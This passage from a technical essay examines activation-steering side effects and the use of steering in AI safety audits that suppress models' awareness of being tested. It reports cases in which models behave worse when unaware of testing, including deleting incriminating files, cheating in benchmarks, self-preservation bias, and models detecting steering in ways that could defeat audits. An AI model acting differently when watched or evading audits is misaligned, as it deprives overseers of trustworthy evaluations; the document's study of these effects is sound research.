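One is a competition test, modeled on experiments in which neuroscientists varied the contrast of a stimulus that the monkey ignored. Here formality competes with security warnings. The steering toward security warnings stays the same, while some prompts call for a slightly formal tone and others for a very formal one. If the vector's overall length is similar across prompts, division lowers the normalized formality reading by the same percentage each time, whereas overlap shifts the reading by the same amount. In a vector of length 20, a perpendicular push of 10 causes enough division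 to lower formality readings of 2 and 8 by 10.6% each. Overlap with a dot product of −0.05 subtracts 0.5 from each reading before normalization, which is 25% of the weak reading and 6% of the strong one.

A variant of the test checks for competition in attention by placing the formal material and the flawed code at different tokens and steering only the code tokens. Each token has its own RMSNorm divisor, so this steering cannot directly shrink the formality reading at the other tokens. If later tokens still take less information from the formal material, competition for attention is a likely cause.

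The test should also measure the competing features just before and just after the next normalization step. At that point, a change before the step comes from overlap, and the change in the vector's length gives the loss from division. The test should then run the same text again with every RMSNorm divisor held at its unsteered value. The side effects that disappear in this second run are the ones that depended on division. Stolfo and colleagues used the same method with LayerNorm to study individual neurons in unsteered models.

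The third proposal is to fit a curve to each side effect, with s as the steering strength:

score = a + b·s + q·s²

Overlap contributes mainly to b and division mainly to q. But a nonzero q alone would be weak evidence of division. For example, steering in either direction reduced credential hunting in Claude Mythos Preview, which would give a negative q, but refusals explain half of that pattern. The case for division is much stronger if random directions of the same length give a similar q and if q shrinks toward zero when the divisors are held fixed.

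### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented, except for the d′ values and the final column, which are calculated from the others. The experimenter tests 200 flawed and 200 clean samples at each strength, and measures formality on clean samples in which the security feature starts at zero. Strength is a fraction of the residual stream's length, and the formality readings are percentages of their unsteered values.

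| Strength | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Formality before normalization | Formality after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 20% | 2% | 1.21 | 95% | 85% |
| 0 | 50% | 7% | 1.48 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 102.5% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 24% | 1.70 | 105% | 94% |
| 1 | 93% | 62% | 1.17 | 110% | 78% |

Someone who counted only hits would choose a strength of 1, but at that strength the assistant also warns about most of the clean code. Sensitivity is highest at 0.25, but the improvement over no steering is uncertain. If the two runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in d′ runs from about −0.1 to +0.8. To have an 80% chance of confirming a change this large, the experimenter would need about 700 samples of each kind.

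At a strength of 0.25, formality seems unaffected because the effects of overlap and division nearly cancel. Averaging the normalized readings at strengths of 0.5 and −0.5 removes the effect of overlap and leaves only that of division, which reduces the reading to 89% of its unsteered value. Random directions of the same length should give about the same figure on average.

### Steering in safety audits

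Anthropic has used steering to check its own safety tests. A model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested, in which case the test is a poor guide to its behavior in real use. To check for this, the researchers push the model's activations away from directions that represent being tested and see whether it behaves worse. But steering could also worsen behavior by impairing the model's judgment, and the researchers could then wrongly conclude that the model had behaved well only because it recognized the test.

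In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* described such a test with 100 artificial scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. Without steering, the model said more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never took a misaligned action. The researchers then suppressed 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were autoencoder features, and four were differences between prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real. Suppressing any of the vectors made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8 or 9% of scenarios.

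Anthropic ran similar experiments for the system card of Claude Opus 4.5, and later for that of Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers set the steering strength differently for each model and used a new kind of control for Mythos Preview:

| Model | Steering strength | Control vectors | Effect of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adjusted by hand for each experiment | Ten random autoencoder features | Fewer mentions of tests, but no misaligned actions |
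| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.25 of the average activation length, at the middle layer | Random autoencoder features | In audits, similar to the awareness vectors but weaker |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.1, with vectors from every layer | Differences between neutral sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving | In audits, smaller or not significant |

The Sonnet 4.5 results favor a real effect of awareness, but less firmly than the zero for random features suggests. If a vector causes no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, and most of the awareness vectors scored between 0 and 5%. The largest effect was nine misaligned actions in 100 scenarios, compared with none in the same scenarios without steering. Its p-value of 0.0039 narrowly misses the 0.0036 threshold set by the strictest correction for testing 14 vectors. An earlier version of the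 model showed larger increases, though, so the finding does not depend on one result.

The random features had the same length as the other autoencoder features, but the researchers did not standardize the lengths of the four prompt-based vectors, so those four had no control of equal length. One of them produced the card's main example, in which the model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have weakened the model's reasoning. It also can't rule out that some vectors combined awareness of tests with ethical behavior, though nothing in the prompts or the feature labels pointed to that.

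The audits of Opus 4.5, in which another model probed for bad behavior in many simulated situations, show why random controls matter. Steering with random features also made behavior somewhat worse, so Anthropic concluded that part of the effect came from pushing the model outside its normal range. A perpendicular push of 0.25 makes the next RMSNorm shrink everything else by only 3%, so division is unlikely to explain much of that part. The strength of 0.1 for Mythos Preview is not necessarily gentler, because the pushes would add up in the residual stream if the researchers steered every layer and the vectors pointed in similar directions.

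Two other evaluations of Opus 4.5 nearly test prompts where the target is absent, because the model rarely mentioned being tested in them. Several awareness vectors still worsened the scores, while others improved them, and random vectors sometimes caused changes just as large. Anthropic reasonably concluded that awareness probably had little influence on those evaluations. It also found that suppressing awareness had no significant effect on a test of practical biology knowledge. This is some reassurance about capabilities, but a non-significant result doesn't show that performance was unchanged.

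For Mythos Preview, the researchers broke the results down by type of behavior, which showed a difference that an overall score would have hidden. Suppressing awareness mainly made the model more cooperative with people who wanted to misuse it. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10.

Steering in both directions can also be informative. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing awareness in a 49-billion-parameter Llama Nemotron model barely changed its self-preservation score, while steering toward awareness lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. The unsteered model used words that suggested awareness in only 0.8% of cases, so there may have been little to suppress. Someone who tried only suppression might have concluded that awareness made no difference.

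Prompts provide a comparison that doesn't involve editing activations directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a marker more often when a prompt resembles an evaluation. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated nearly eliminated the marker, and prompts generally worked better than steering vectors. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, a recent production model, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The result is tentative and comes from one environment, but it suggests that awareness of being tested can matter a great deal in newer models.

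The white-box section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no steering to suppress evaluation awareness. The researchers instead used a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. In some cases, the translations indicated that the model thought an environment was fake and took an unauthorized action anyway. Reading activations has no side effects on the model, but it can't show what the model would have done without the awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes this criticism of the next card, for Mythos 5.2. That card linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts but included little about whether the awareness made behavior better or worse.

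### Models that notice steering

A model might also detect that something has changed its activations. This could defeat the purpose of an audit, because the change would be good evidence that the model is being tested.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added concept vectors to production Claude models, which detected them unreliably. Fonseca Rivera and Africa then showed in *Steering Awareness* (2025) that training can make detection much more reliable. They fine-tuned seven open models to report whether a vector had been added and which concept it represented, then tested them on 121 concepts that were not in the training data. The best model detected 95.5% of the vectors and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. Before training, the seven models detected between 0 and 8%. None of the trained models reported a vector when there wasn't one.

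Detection depended on direction as well as strength. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was near zero at strengths below 1 and exceeded 90% at a strength of 2. The trained model detected other kinds of steering vector only if they pointed in roughly the same direction as the kind used in training, and it correctly reported no concept for 94% of random vectors of equal length. So if an awareness vector changes behavior and a random vector doesn't, that can't rule out noticing, because the model may have noticed only the awareness vector.

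Being able to notice steering did not help the models resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered Gemma 2 9B toward wrong answers, it gave the intended wrong answer 14.1% of the time before detection training and 39.6% afterward. Some of the difference comes from how they measured success. Under strong steering, the untrained models often produced garbled text, which counted as failed steering, while the trained models stayed fluent. The training itself also lowered Gemma's score on a general knowledge test from 73.9% to 51.1%. The experiment therefore does not show that the ability to notice steering makes a model easier to steer.

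Models without such training rarely report steering, but this is weak evidence that they don't detect it internally. Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite work by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026), who found signs of detection in the internal activity of open models, though the final layers suppressed those signs. An auditor could ask the model whether anything has interfered with its processing, in separate runs with the awareness vector, with random vectors and with no steering. Reports of interference in the unsteered runs would be false alarms, so the auditor could also calculate a d′ for detecting steering.
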